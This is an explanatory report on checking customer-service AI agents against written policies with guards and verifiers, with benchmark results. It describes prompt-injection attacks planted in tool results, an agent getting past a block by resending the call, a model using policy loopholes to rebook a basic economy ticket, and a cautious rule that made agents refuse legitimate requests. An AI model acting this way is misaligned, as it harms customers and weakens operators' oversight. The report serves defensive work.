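In four of the factual errors, Claude classified a booking made 23 hours earlier as too old for the 24-hour window. But 43 of the disagreements were about what the consent rule means. A better judge wouldn't resolve these, because the rule's text allows more than one answer.

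When the researchers added two retail rules to catch cases like the three missed violations, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. Anyone who reports compliance should state which rules they tested and how they interpreted them, and should calculate the result under each plausible interpretation, as these researchers did.

Contradictory policy text is worse than ambiguous text, because no set of rules can be faithful to both sides. Cuadron and colleagues found contradictory booking policies in the original airline tasks. The compiler can detect one simple kind of contradiction, where two rules require different order statuses before the same tool can run. Most contradictions still require a person to notice them and decide which side to follow.

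### LeanGuard's policy language

Sankar and colleagues published LeanGuard, a Lean gate, in November 2026. A language model drafted its rules from the written policies, and people reviewed and corrected them.

There are three kinds of rule. A **permit** makes an action eligible, and the guard denies any action without one. For example, the telecom agent has no permit for the tools on the customer's phone. A **requirement** is a condition that must also be met, such as the customer owning the reservation. A **forbid** blocks an action whatever permits it has, and suits operations that nobody can authorize. The rules for the three customer-service domains contain no forbids because they express each prohibition as a requirement. For example, they require that a cancellation be eligible.

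Many rules depend on what happened earlier, so the language has three operators for looking back through the history of the conversation. They could apply to a cancellation like this:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PREVIOUS | A condition held at the event just before | The last event was the customer's "yes" |
| ONCE | A condition held at some earlier point | The agent has read this reservation |
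| SINCE | A condition has held ever since another event | Nothing has changed in the reservation since the customer's "yes" |

Suppose the agent reads the reservation, the customer agrees to cancel, and the agent looks up the flight's status before it tries to cancel. The examples for ONCE and SINCE are true, but the status lookup makes the PREVIOUS example false. If the agent had added a bag to the reservation instead of looking up the status, the SINCE example would be false too. SINCE is usually the better choice for consent, because a harmless lookup doesn't make the customer's answer outdated. Rule authors can also limit an operator to a time period, or to events that involve a particular customer or reservation.

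### The decision formula

When the agent proposes a call, the guard collects the permits p, requirements r and forbids f that apply to it, and decides as follows:

allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ no errors

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The guard allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and the guard evaluates all of them without an error.

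For example, the customer with the 13-day-old economy booking has no insurance and no cancelled flight. The agent has a permit for `cancel_reservation` and has read the reservation. The customer owns the reservation and has said yes. But the eligibility requirement is false, and every requirement must be true for the formula to be true, so the guard denies the call.

The last condition prevents missing data from counting as permission. Suppose a rule requires that the customer has not flown any part of the trip, and the flight dates are missing. A poorly written program might find no record of a flown segment and treat the requirement as met. LeanGuard treats the missing dates as an error and denies the call.

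### What the theorem proves

The code that evaluates these rules could contain a bug, such as searching the history in the wrong direction for SINCE. To rule this out, Sankar and colleagues wrote a separate mathematical definition of each logical operator, using a Lean library for logic about sequences of events. They then proved that for every policy and history, the code allows a call only if the formula above is true under that definition. Lean checks the proof when the operator builds the policy, so the guard doesn't have to prove anything during a conversation.

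If the assumptions hold, the agent can't carry out a change that the Lean rules forbid, whatever the customer says and however badly the model reasons. These are the assumptions:

- The program that reads the operator's database reports its contents accurately.
- Every call that could have consequences goes through the guard.
- The Lean rules say what the operator meant.

The proof also doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of the customer's consent.

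The third assumption is the hardest to guarantee. If someone had written the backwards telecom rule in Lean, the theorem would still be true, and the guard would reliably block nearly every legitimate payment request. Such a proof can rule out errors in the code that applies the rules, but it can't show that the rules match the policy. The replay test is much less rigorous, but it caught a mistake that this theorem could not.

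### LeanGuard's results

With the guard, the Qwen agents made no changes that the Lean rules forbid, compared with at least 33 without it. The zero follows from the design, since the guard runs only calls that the rules allow.

Sankar and colleagues also tried two other guards, ToolSafe and Progent, on the same tasks. Changes that broke the Lean rules took effect in 1.6% of conversations with ToolSafe, 2.6% with Progent and 2.0% with no guard. Neither guard's rate differed significantly from the rate with no guard. The comparison favors LeanGuard because it counts only violations of LeanGuard's own rules.

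The guard's cost in completed tasks varied by domain:

| Domain | No guard | Guard, with an explanation after each block |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 68.8% | 71.2% |
| Retail | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 75.8% |

One likely reason for the drop in retail is a rule that lets the agent modify each order only once. The rule is stricter than the benchmark's policy, and it rejected 158 calls. The experiment doesn't isolate the rule's effect, but it shows how an agent can refuse customers' requests because the rule writers interpreted the policy cautiously.

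The explanations helped agents recover from denied calls. When the guard only reported that it hadn't run the call, overall success was 68.9%, significantly lower than the 72.7% without a guard. Naming the broken rule and adding a hint raised success by about half of that difference. Agents that received explanations later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the actions the guard had denied, compared with 5.5% without explanations. Both figures are low, partly because many of the denied actions were ones the agent should never have taken.

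The rules also left parts of the policies uncovered. The language model flagged 9.7% of the conversations without the guard and still flagged 6.5% of those with the guard and explanations. It flagged 97 calls in those conversations, and 34 of them involved behavior that no Lean rule covered, such as handing a customer to a human too early. In many of the other cases, the model was probably wrong because it lacked some of the facts. For example, it flagged agents for switching on roaming for customers whose phones were recorded as being abroad.

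### Repairs with a proof

Because the policy is a Lean program, Lean can also search for a similar call that the policy would allow. If a retail agent tries to refund a return to the wrong payment method, the search keeps the order and the items, tries other payment methods, and returns the first version it can prove acceptable. It tries at most 32 edits, and only those that the policy's writers have defined as keeping to the customer's intent.

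The researchers ran this search on 1,613 denied calls from finished conversations. Only 252 were denied because of the values in the call, which an edit might fix. The rest needed something else, such as an earlier lookup, the customer's consent or no call at all. The search found a proved repair for 88 of the 252 (35%), typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of the repairs were simple changes to the payment method, with 64 sending a refund to the original method and 18 charging a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate.

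Agents never received these repairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether providing them would improve results. In 22 cases, the agent later made the same correction on its own, and it completed 16 of those tasks. It completed only 7 of the 66 tasks where it didn't make the correction. This suggests that the repairs were often what the task needed, but agents that found them may also have been more capable in general.

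The policy allows a proved repair, but the customer may not want it. For example, someone who asked to use a travel certificate may not want to pay by card. An operator using this search in live conversations would still need the agent to offer the corrected version and get a new confirmation.

### When the wording permits too much

An agent can also follow every sentence of a policy and still produce a result the policy was apparently meant to prevent. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a τ²-bench task in which a distressed customer wants to move his basic economy booking by two days. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the benchmark expects the agent to refuse.

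Claude Opus 4.5 relied on another sentence in the policy: "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". It proposed upgrading him to economy for a fee and then changing his flights, which the policy allows for economy tickets. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, it also sometimes got around the rule by cancelling the basic economy booking and making a new one for the dates the customer wanted, on the grounds that this wasn't a modification. It used both workarounds without being told to look for loopholes, apparently out of sympathy. When one customer needed to travel after a death in the family, its reasoning included "This is heartbreaking".

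Anthropic's announcement calls the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)", while its system card treats it as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. There is a reasonable case for the announcement's view, since a customer who pays the economy fare gets what other economy customers get. The case is much weaker if the agent then downgrades the booking again, because the customer ends up with a basic economy ticket with different flights, which the rule seems designed to prevent.

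When Anthropic added a statement that the policy was meant to prevent modifications by any route, the model stopped using the loopholes. This is an easy fix, but the operator has to discover the loophole first, and more capable models will probably find more of them.

Loopholes also make scores harder to interpret. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On versions that Anthropic had corrected, Opus scored 87.8% and Sonnet 77.4%. The corrections fixed other faults too, so the loopholes explain only part of the difference. Anthropic advised against using the original tasks to measure how well models follow a policy. It sent its corrections to the benchmark's maintainers, and Barres and colleagues credit it with several of the fixes they adopted in March 2026.

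Turning the policy into code doesn't close the upgrade loophole by itself. A gate that checks each call against the current database would allow the upgrade, because basic economy customers may change cabin, and would then allow the flight change, because the ticket is now economy. The compiled gate in *NOMOS* would block the upgrade, but only because its basic economy rule wrongly blocks all cabin changes.

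In LeanGuard's language, a rule could use ONCE to reject flight changes for any reservation that was in basic economy earlier in the conversation. That would close the loophole without blocking ordinary upgrades. It would also reject a flight change for a customer who upgraded because economy tickets can be changed, even though the airline might be happy to sell her that upgrade. The policy doesn't specify whether the airline wants to allow this, so someone at the airline has to decide before anyone writes the rule.

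## How can checks cover a procedure that runs over many turns?

Checks can cover a long procedure if they run throughout the conversation and if code, rather than the agent, tracks each request's progress. In simulated telecom support, a system built this way raised the share of tasks that a GPT 5.4 agent passed in all four trials from 19% to 61%. A verifier that checked only tool calls that change data raised it to 20%.

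### When the order of steps matters

Before an airline agent cancels a booking, it can read the record, ask for the reason and get consent in almost any order, so a check on the `cancel_reservation` call can catch any step it skipped. In telecom support, by contrast, the agent has to find a cause, have the customer fix it, and confirm that the fix worked before moving on. Picture messages need mobile data, and mobile data needs network service, so the agent has to check service first.

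Many of the fixes involve phone settings, such as airplane mode, that only the customer can change. If airplane mode is the only problem, the agent can resolve the complaint without a mutating call, so a verifier triggered by such calls never runs. Other required steps come after the mutating call. When a customer pays an overdue bill, the agent has to check that the bill's status has changed to paid before telling her so, and a verifier that runs before the payment can't ensure that the agent does this.

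Kang and colleagues counted by hand the requirements in the three policies that make one action wait for the outcome of another. These were 2 of the 43 airline requirements, 1 of the 28 in retail, and 27 of the 50 in telecom. A gate can check some of these against the earlier conversation, as LeanGuard's temporal operators do, but it runs only when the agent makes a tool call, so it can't stop the agent from giving the customer an instruction too early.

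Long procedures are also hard for agents. When Barres and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the telecom tasks in 2025, the models' success rates were close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Rewriting the policy as detailed workflows helped only slightly. Success rates were also 18 to 25 points lower when the models had to guide a customer than when they could operate the phone themselves.

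### How PolicyGuide tracks progress

In August 2026, Kang and colleagues published PolicyGuide, which turns a policy into a graph of steps connected by arrows. Each step specifies who must act, what they must do, and how to tell when the step is complete. Some steps are branches, and others each authorize one specific mutating tool. GPT 5.4 wrote one graph for each domain. Software then checked the graphs for problems such as unreachable steps and nonexistent tools, and the researchers compared the graphs with the policies by hand. The telecom graph has 127 steps, five of which authorize a mutating tool.

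Each time the customer sends a message, the following happens before the agent responds:

1. The program gives a verifier the policy, the tool definitions, the graph, the conversation, and a stored record of each open request and its position in the graph.
2. The verifier updates the list of requests. It adds new ones at the start of the graph, drops any that the customer has abandoned, and merges duplicates.
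3. For each request, it judges whether the conversation satisfies the current step. If so, it follows the matching arrow to the next step, and it continues until it reaches an unmet step or the end.
4. It combines what is missing into one message of guidance, such as which tool to call with which arguments, or what to ask the customer.
5. The program stores the new positions and passes the guidance to the agent.

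A language model judges whether each step is complete. Ordinary code stores each request's position in the graph, rejects steps that don't exist there, and keeps the list of mutating tools that are currently authorized. The verifier therefore doesn't have to work out each request's progress again from a long conversation.

If the agent tries an unauthorized mutating call, the program blocks it and runs the verifier again. But it normally does this only once per customer message, so an agent that immediately resends the call gets it through. In a test that forced ten retries at each of 13 points in saved conversations, all 130 calls went through. An operator that needs to rule out a particular action would have to add a permanent gate.

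### A customer with two problems

Suppose a customer can't send picture messages and also wants to pay an overdue bill. She doesn't know that the company has suspended her line because of the bill. The conversation below is made up, but it follows the telecom rules and shows how PolicyGuide should handle both problems.

| Customer's message | Pictures: first unmet step | Bill: first unmet step | Guidance to the agent |
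|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't send pictures, and I need to pay my bill." | Identify the customer | Identify the customer | Ask for her phone number |
| Gives her number | Look up the account | Look up the account | Look up her account, line and bills, then ask her to check the status bar, SIM and network settings |
| "There's no service. Airplane mode is off and the rest looks fine." | Restore service, which first requires payment | Get consent for a payment request | Tell her the amount and ask whether to send the request |
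| "Yes, send it." | Unchanged | Send the payment request | Send it and ask her to accept it |
| "I've accepted it." | Unchanged | Take the payment | Take it, check that the bill is now paid, and tell her |
| "Great. What about the pictures?" | Resume the line, if her contract hasn't ended | Complete | Resume the line, then ask her to restart the phone and check for service |
| "I have service again." | Test mobile data | Complete | Ask her to run a speed test |
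| "The speed is excellent." | Test picture messages | Complete | Ask her to try sending a picture |

While the agent deals with the bill, the picture request stays at the same step. After the payment, the verifier continues from there instead of starting the diagnosis again. If the final test failed, the verifier would move on to the remaining causes in the manual, such as Wi-Fi calling or missing permissions for the messaging app.

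The agent makes only three mutating calls here, to send the payment request, take the payment and resume the line. A verifier that checked only these calls could not intervene if the agent then failed to have her restart the phone.

### When a verifier has to run

Kang and colleagues also proved when a verifier has to run to guarantee that an agent follows a procedure. They assume that the verifier is always right and that the agent can't carry out any action the verifier rejects. A conversation is on track if there is still some way to finish it that follows the procedure. Under these assumptions, every conversation stays on track if and only if the verifier runs before every agent action that could take it off track.

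One of the proof's two directions goes step by step. Every conversation starts on track. If the verifier runs before each action that could take the conversation off track, it rejects that action, so the conversation is still on track at the next step. The same argument applies at every later step, so the whole conversation stays on track.

Now suppose the verifier doesn't check one of these actions. Nothing prevents the agent from taking it, so there is no guarantee that the agent will follow the procedure. A later check can't repair the mistake, because by definition no continuation of an off-track conversation follows the procedure.

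Checking mutating calls alone is enough only if an agent's first mistake is always one of those calls. In telecom, the first mistake could easily be telling the customer to change a setting before diagnosing the problem.

The theorem is close to common sense, since a check can't prevent an action that has already happened. It is mainly useful as a design test, in which an operator lists the ways an agent might first depart from the procedure and sees whether a check runs before each one.

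PolicyGuide doesn't pass this test, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. If the agent takes a payment and immediately tells the customer her bill is paid, the verifier doesn't run between those two steps. The verifier can also misjudge a step, and the agent can ignore its guidance. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect more frequent checks to help, but it doesn't guarantee PolicyGuide's performance.

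### PolicyGuide's results

The experiment compared PolicyGuide with PolicyGuard, which checks only mutating calls, and with a baseline that had no checks. GPT 5.4 was both the agent and the verifier. The table shows how many tasks the agent passed in all four trials, with pass^4 in brackets.

| Domain | No check | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | 23 (0.46) | 29 (0.58) | 31 (0.62) |
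| Retail, 114 tasks | 68 (0.60) | 69 (0.61) | 70 (0.61) |
| Telecom, 114 tasks | 22 (0.19) | 23 (0.20) | 70 (0.61) |
| Mean pass^4 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Most of the gain in the mean comes from telecom, where the 95% confidence interval for the improvement over no check runs from 0.32 to 0.53. In the airline and retail domains, PolicyGuide wasn't significantly better than PolicyGuard. This is consistent with ordered requirements being common in telecom and rare in the other two domains.

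PolicyGuide also helped agents complete permitted changes. Of the 71 telecom tasks that call for a change, the number agents always passed rose from 3 to 39 with PolicyGuide but fell to 2 with PolicyGuard. PolicyGuide was slightly worse at refusing forbidden airline requests. Agents always passed 22 of those 24 tasks with PolicyGuide and all 24 with PolicyGuard.

Other models could use the airline graph that GPT 5.4 had written. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass^4 was 0.68 with PolicyGuide and 0.60 with PolicyGuard, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with either system.

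The telecom baseline is suspiciously low. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model scored 98.9% on the telecom tasks, while Kang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 38.4% for the same model without a check and 86.6% with PolicyGuide. The test set-ups differed, possibly in how much the model could reason before acting. Stanford AIMS Lab's benchmark database entry, *tau2-bench*, lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. PolicyGuide clearly helped an agent that struggled with long procedures, but it can't add much to the success rate of one that already solves nearly every task.

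Since telecom scoring tests only the final state, two of the researchers also checked the order of steps. They independently drew up rules for it, reconciled them, and applied them to four trials of 40 telecom tasks:

| Set-up | Successful runs, of 160 | Successful runs that followed the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 79 | 28 |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

Even with PolicyGuide, 52 successful runs broke at least one of the rules. Nobody has published a similar audit of OpenAI's runs, so it isn't clear how many of them would pass.

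Ten of PolicyGuide's 18 failures in this test began when the verifier told the agent to transfer the customer to a human even though the policy offered a repair. In the other eight, the agent said that a transfer was necessary but never made it, and the verifier didn't run again in time.

Skipped lookups also became less common. In successful runs of tasks that called for a change, the share of changes made without a required lookup fell from 25.4% to 15.6% in the airline domain and from 47.6% to 34.7% in retail.

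### Who should keep track of progress?

PolicyGuide combines a graph, a separate verifier and stored positions. To see what each contributes, the researchers tested two reduced versions. The first put the graph in the agent's own prompt and removed the verifier, stored positions and guidance. The second still ran the verifier after every customer message but gave it only the policy text, so it had no graph position to store.

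They also tested *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system for the same problem. The operator writes down which steps must come before each tool call and before certain replies. Code shows the agent which steps aren't available yet, then rejects a proposed step if its preconditions aren't met. In a hospital booking, for example, a patient may say "Just tell me the result of the appointment", but the agent can't announce a result until it has called the booking tool.

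The table shows how many tasks the GPT 5.4 agent passed in all four trials.

| Set-up | Airline, of 50 | Retail, of 40 | Telecom, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 23 | 23 | 10 |
| Agent with the graph in its prompt | 24 | 14 | 13 |
| Verifier with the policy text only | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| FlowAgent | not tested | not tested | 14 |
| PolicyGuide | 31 | 29 | 27 |

Giving the agent the graph was a poor substitute for tracking its progress, and it made retail results considerably worse. A verifier without the graph did little better than the agent alone. PolicyGuide's advantage is clearest on the 19 telecom tasks in this set that call for a change, where it always passed 13 and each reduced version always passed one.

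This supports keeping the record of progress outside the agent, but it doesn't show which part of PolicyGuide is responsible. The set-up that gave the agent the graph removed the second model, the stored positions and the regular reminders all at once. No set-up gave the agent both the graph and positions stored by code, which would have shown whether it needs a second model.

The agent with the graph in its prompt succeeded in only 78 of 160 telecom runs, but it followed the procedure in 63 of those 78 (81%), compared with 63% of PolicyGuide's successes. This may be because it succeeded on the easier tasks, but agents can apparently follow a graph quite faithfully in the conversations they complete.

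The FlowAgent comparison is fair in that both systems used the same procedure, because software converted PolicyGuide's telecom graph into FlowAgent's format. FlowAgent probably scored low because its code checked for missing and repeated tool calls by the agent, while much of the work happens on the customer's phone. However, PolicyGuide's developers ran the test, and the automatic conversion may have lowered FlowAgent's score.

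Shi and colleagues found that FlowAgent helped when simulated users changed their minds, skipped steps or avoided questions. On their own company's workflows, GPT-4o's success rate in these conversations was 32.0% with FlowAgent and at most 18.2% with the workflow in its prompt. On two public data sets, FlowAgent roughly doubled the success rate, but only to 10.2% and 7.2%.

FlowAgent both tells an agent in advance what comes next and rejects its mistakes. On two of the three data sets tested, removing the rejections lowered scores by less than 2 points, and then removing the advance guidance lowered them by another 8 to 12. On the third, the rejections mattered more. Telling an agent what comes next can therefore be at least as useful as blocking its mistakes.

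### Showing the agent one step at a time

Code can also track progress without a verifier. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated conversations in online retail, loan applications and telecom. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which supplies agents to call centers.

Agents received the same procedures in two forms. The static prompt contained the whole procedure, written as if-then statements, and all the tools. In the step-by-step version, the prompt contained only the current step and its tools. After each tool result, code tested a condition such as `riskLevel == 'acceptable'` and replaced the prompt with the one for the next step.

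A conversation scored zero if the agent left out a required tool call, added one or made them in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score was the share of arguments that were correct. These are the averages:

| Model | Whole procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 | 0.330 |

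With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o-mini did better than the larger GPT-4o did with the whole procedure. GPT-4o's own gain came entirely from conversations where something went wrong:

| Situation | Whole procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer lacks required information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

In one telecom conversation, the customer didn't have her customer ID. GPT-4o, which was given the whole procedure, replied "No problem at all!" and offered to move on to other tasks. GPT-4o-mini, which was given step-by-step prompts, said it couldn't continue without the ID.

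Part of this advantage follows from the design. An agent that can't see the later tools can't call them too early, which is what the score rewards. The restriction can also make an agent less helpful. After a failed identity check, one step-by-step agent couldn't tell a customer whether there was an outage in her area, which many companies would tell anyone. The procedure in the graph required the identity check first, so the score counts withholding the answer as correct.

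Step-by-step prompts also don't ensure that the agent enters the right details. One customer gave her credit score as 720, but agents of both kinds used 700, an example value from the tool's description.

Observe.AI uses the step-by-step design for more than 6,000 calls a day, which is good evidence that the design is practical. But Balaji and colleagues don't report how often those calls followed the procedure, and the models in their experiment are old.

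Whether operators should use code or a verifier depends on what determines the next step. Code can choose the step when it depends on a tool result, such as a risk level, but has difficulty when the customer describes what she sees on her phone or raises a second problem halfway through. A language model can help interpret those messages, and code can still store the result.

### Tracking requests in a car

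A car's voice assistant also has to remember several requests and follow a written policy. In August 2026, Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, described a harness, a program around the agent that checks each draft response before the driver hears it or the car acts on it:

1. At the start of the conversation, a language model compiles the policy into rules, some of which code can execute.
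2. The program adds each request from the driver to a list of outstanding requests.
3. The agent drafts a reply, tool calls or both. If the draft would change something in the car, the program can sample several drafts and take the set of calls that occurs most often.
4. Code runs 25 checks on the draft. A second language model reviews uncertain findings and can discard them, but it can't overrule the definite ones.
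5. The agent revises the draft until no problems remain or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. If definite problems remain after that, it gets one more revision.

The program then releases the response, even if the last revision didn't fix everything.

One rule requires the agent to close any window more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. If the agent's draft only turns on the air conditioning, code computes the car's resulting state and gives the agent the two missing calls, one to close each front window.

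These checks also cover what the agent tells the driver. If the agent claims to have closed all the windows but hasn't, the program returns the draft. The list of requests helps the program detect when the agent says it has finished before it has. Unlike PolicyGuide, the list doesn't record how far each request has progressed.

The harness competed in CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. Each of 30 tasks had three trials.

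| Measure | Organizers' baseline | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Passed at least once | 20 tasks (66.7%) | 24 tasks (80.0%) |
| Passed all three times | 15 tasks (50.0%) | 16 tasks (53.3%) |

One extra task is too little evidence to show that the harness makes the agent more consistent. With the harness, the agent passed more tasks at least once, but it had mixed results on eight tasks, compared with five for the baseline. Bouchekir and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the agent writing a different draft each time and to gaps in the compiled rules.

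The harness did best on tasks where the agent had to admit that something was unavailable, always passing 7 of 10. It did worst on ambiguous requests, always passing 4 of 10. Code can check whether the agent asked the driver a question, but it can't easily check whether one was needed. The researchers didn't report testing the list, the vote or the revision rounds separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

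## Which statements should a check accept as evidence?

A check should take facts from stored records and consent from the user. It should accept a user's word about a fact only if no record can verify it, and it should never treat text in a tool result, or the agent's own summary, as permission. In one experiment, restricting evidence this way cut the success rate of attacks on a banking agent from 46.5% to zero. The restriction also blocked a legitimate payment because the agent had found the account number in a bill.

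### Who can settle what

Suppose a customer says she booked this morning and wants to cancel. A check should take the booking time from the airline's records rather than from her claim, but it should accept her statement that she wants to cancel, because that decision is hers.

| Source | Example | Can settle | Can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored records | The creation time in a reservation | Dates, prices, status, ownership | What the user wants |
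| The user's claims about facts | "I booked this morning" | Facts that only the user knows, if the policy accepts her word | Anything the operator has on record |
| The user's choices and consent | "Yes, cancel it" | What the user wants and has agreed to | Whether the policy allows it |
| Text in tool results | An email, a review or a note in a file | What that text contains | Permission, consent or a change to the policy |

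Tool calls return both stored records and text written by other people, so a check has to distinguish between them. For example, the booking software itself records when a reservation was created, but almost anyone could have written an email or a review. A program can separate the two by reading only particular fields.

Sometimes the user's claim is the only evidence available. An airline has no record of an insured customer's health, for example, and only a telecom customer can see whether her phone has service. The operator has to decide in advance which of these claims to accept and when to ask for a document instead. The clinic patient's claim to be a Gold member differs because the clinic could look it up.

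A customer's consent also has limits. She can agree to pay a fare difference, but she can't waive the 24-hour rule or approve a change to someone else's booking.

A check should not accept the agent's own summary as evidence. A message saying that the agent has verified a booking looks the same whether the agent read the record, believed the customer or misunderstood the policy. The check can read the record directly, and it needs the agent's messages only to work out what the customer agreed to. For example, if the agent offered a refund to a credit card and then tries to send it to a gift card, the customer hasn't agreed to that call.

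### How often agents act on misleading statements

Agents don't reliably keep these sources apart. Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025), in *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, ran 11 open-weight models on 197 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, with and without a misleading statement written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used two kinds of statement:

- **From the user.** One sentence in the user's message claims that a plausible but wrong operation will do the job. It comes in a confident and a hedged version.
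- **From a function.** A tool's result includes a note that looks like a system policy and contradicts what the user wants. A real tool could return something similar if nobody had updated it.

An agent complied if it called the function that the statement pointed to at least once in the same turn.

| Misleading statement | Average compliance | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| User, confident | 36.3% | 28.4–47.5% |
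| User, hedged | 27.7% | 21.3–41.3% |
| Function | 27.8% | 17.3–41.1% |

The figure for functions may be too low. The note appeared only if the agent called a particular tool at the right moment, so some agents never saw it. The figure could also be too high, because agents might have made some of the calls without any misleading statement.

When no misleading statement was present, the models completed 63.2% of the tasks on average. The type of misleading statement that harmed each model most lowered its success rate by an average of 16.9 percentage points, and by 23.4 points for Qwen3 14B.

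Agents also followed the function's note in some tasks they completed. A model followed it in 14.5% of the tasks it completed both with and without the note, and in 57.1% of the tasks it completed only without the note. A test that scores only the final state would miss the cases where the agent followed the note and still completed the task, even though the agent may have read or changed something it had no reason to touch.

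These statements were about which operation to use, not about facts such as a booking date, and following a user's suggestion isn't always a mistake. The models were also fairly small and from 2025, so current agents may comply less often. Still, the results are a good reason not to let the agent decide which statements count as evidence.

### Three ways to restrict evidence

The compiled gate in *NOMOS*, LeanGuard and PolicyGuide all ignore the agent's own claims, but they get their facts in different ways.

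| | Compiled gate | LeanGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Fields in tool results | The program's own snapshot of the database | Tool results, as a language model reads them |
| Consent | The user's messages | A confirmation on a separate screen | The user's messages, as a language model reads them |
| Other text in tool results | Never evidence | Never evidence | Not clearly separated from facts |

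Sankar and colleagues illustrate LeanGuard with a retail exchange. The agent follows an instruction planted in a tool's output and tries to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The guard denies the call because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on her account. It would still deny the call if the planted text claimed that she had approved the charge. After the denial, the agent asks the customer, she confirms the exchange, and the corrected call goes through.

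This depends on recording consent accurately. In one of LeanGuard's tests, the simulated confirmation screen recorded a customer's approval but not the most she was willing to pay.

PolicyGuide gives its verifier similar rules in a prompt. If the user states a fact that affects eligibility, the verifier has to tell the agent to look it up, and a tool result overrides the user's claim. The agent's calculations count only if their inputs are established and the verifier works through them step by step. If the verifier followed these rules literally, it would stop an insured customer from cancelling because of illness, since no tool can confirm that she is ill. It would also accept tool results as true, so it has to notice for itself when part of a result is something a stranger wrote.

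Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on 20 airline tasks, with four trials each, in which persuasive customers falsely claimed to be eligible. The GPT 5.4 agent made the forbidden change in 20.0% of trials with no check, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard differed by only three trials out of 80, which isn't good evidence that PolicyGuide resists false claims better. The test also didn't include planted text in tool results.

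### The bill-payment example

Planting instructions in content that an agent reads is a form of prompt injection. AgentDojo, a public benchmark, combines ordinary tasks with planted instructions and tests whether the attacker's goal was reached. It has no written policies, so *NOMOS* introduces a one-page policy for the benchmark's banking tasks and compiles it into three rules. One rule allows payments only to recipients whom the account holder has named in the conversation or who already appear in the account's transaction history.

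In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. She names the file but doesn't give an account number.

| Recipient | Where the account number appears | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker | Only in the file | Refuse |
| The company that sent the bill | Only in the file | Refuse |
| Someone the user named | In her message | Allow |
| Someone in the transaction history | In the bank's records | Allow |

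The rule stops the attacker, but it also stops the payment the user asked for, because both account numbers come from the same file. A rule that accepted whatever account the bill contains, on the reasonable argument that the user approved it, would also accept an account number that an attacker had put there.

A bank could have the agent show the user the account number and ask her to confirm it, so the check would rely on her consent instead of text from a file. AgentDojo can't test this because its users give one instruction and never reply. Confirmation also wouldn't help a user who approves a wrong number without comparing it with anything. If the bank kept verified account numbers for companies that send bills, the check could use those instead.

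The transaction history also has a weakness. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent followed a planted instruction but sent the money to someone already in the history. The gate allowed these payments, which totaled $710. Another of its rules requires the user to have asked for a change, but counts any payment to a known recipient as requested. A stricter rule would have to connect each payment to a request for that payment. Operators should also decide which entries in the history make a recipient trustworthy, for example by counting only accounts the customer has paid before.

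### Results on the banking tasks

The researchers compared the gate with several other safeguards, using Gemma 4 as the agent. They tested each safeguard on 288 runs with an attack and 48 without.

| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
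| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Limiting the tools for each task | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| Compiled gate | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

With the gate in place, the agent still tried to carry out the attacker's instruction in 122 of the 288 runs, and the gate blocked every attempt. The researchers also wrote attacks that falsely claimed the account holder had approved the change. These succeeded in 34.7% of runs without the gate and in none of the 144 runs with it. This is the most direct evidence that ignoring such claims works, although an independent attacker might have found an attack the researchers didn't think of.

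Without an attack, the agent completed 34 of 48 runs with the gate and 38 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 20.8 percentage points to a gain of 2.1. The gate blocked only three actions in these runs, the legitimate bill payment twice and a refund that the agent had addressed to the user's own account once, so part of the loss is probably due to chance. But the researchers had revised the policy after looking at runs without attacks, so the loss could be larger under a policy they hadn't adjusted to these tasks.

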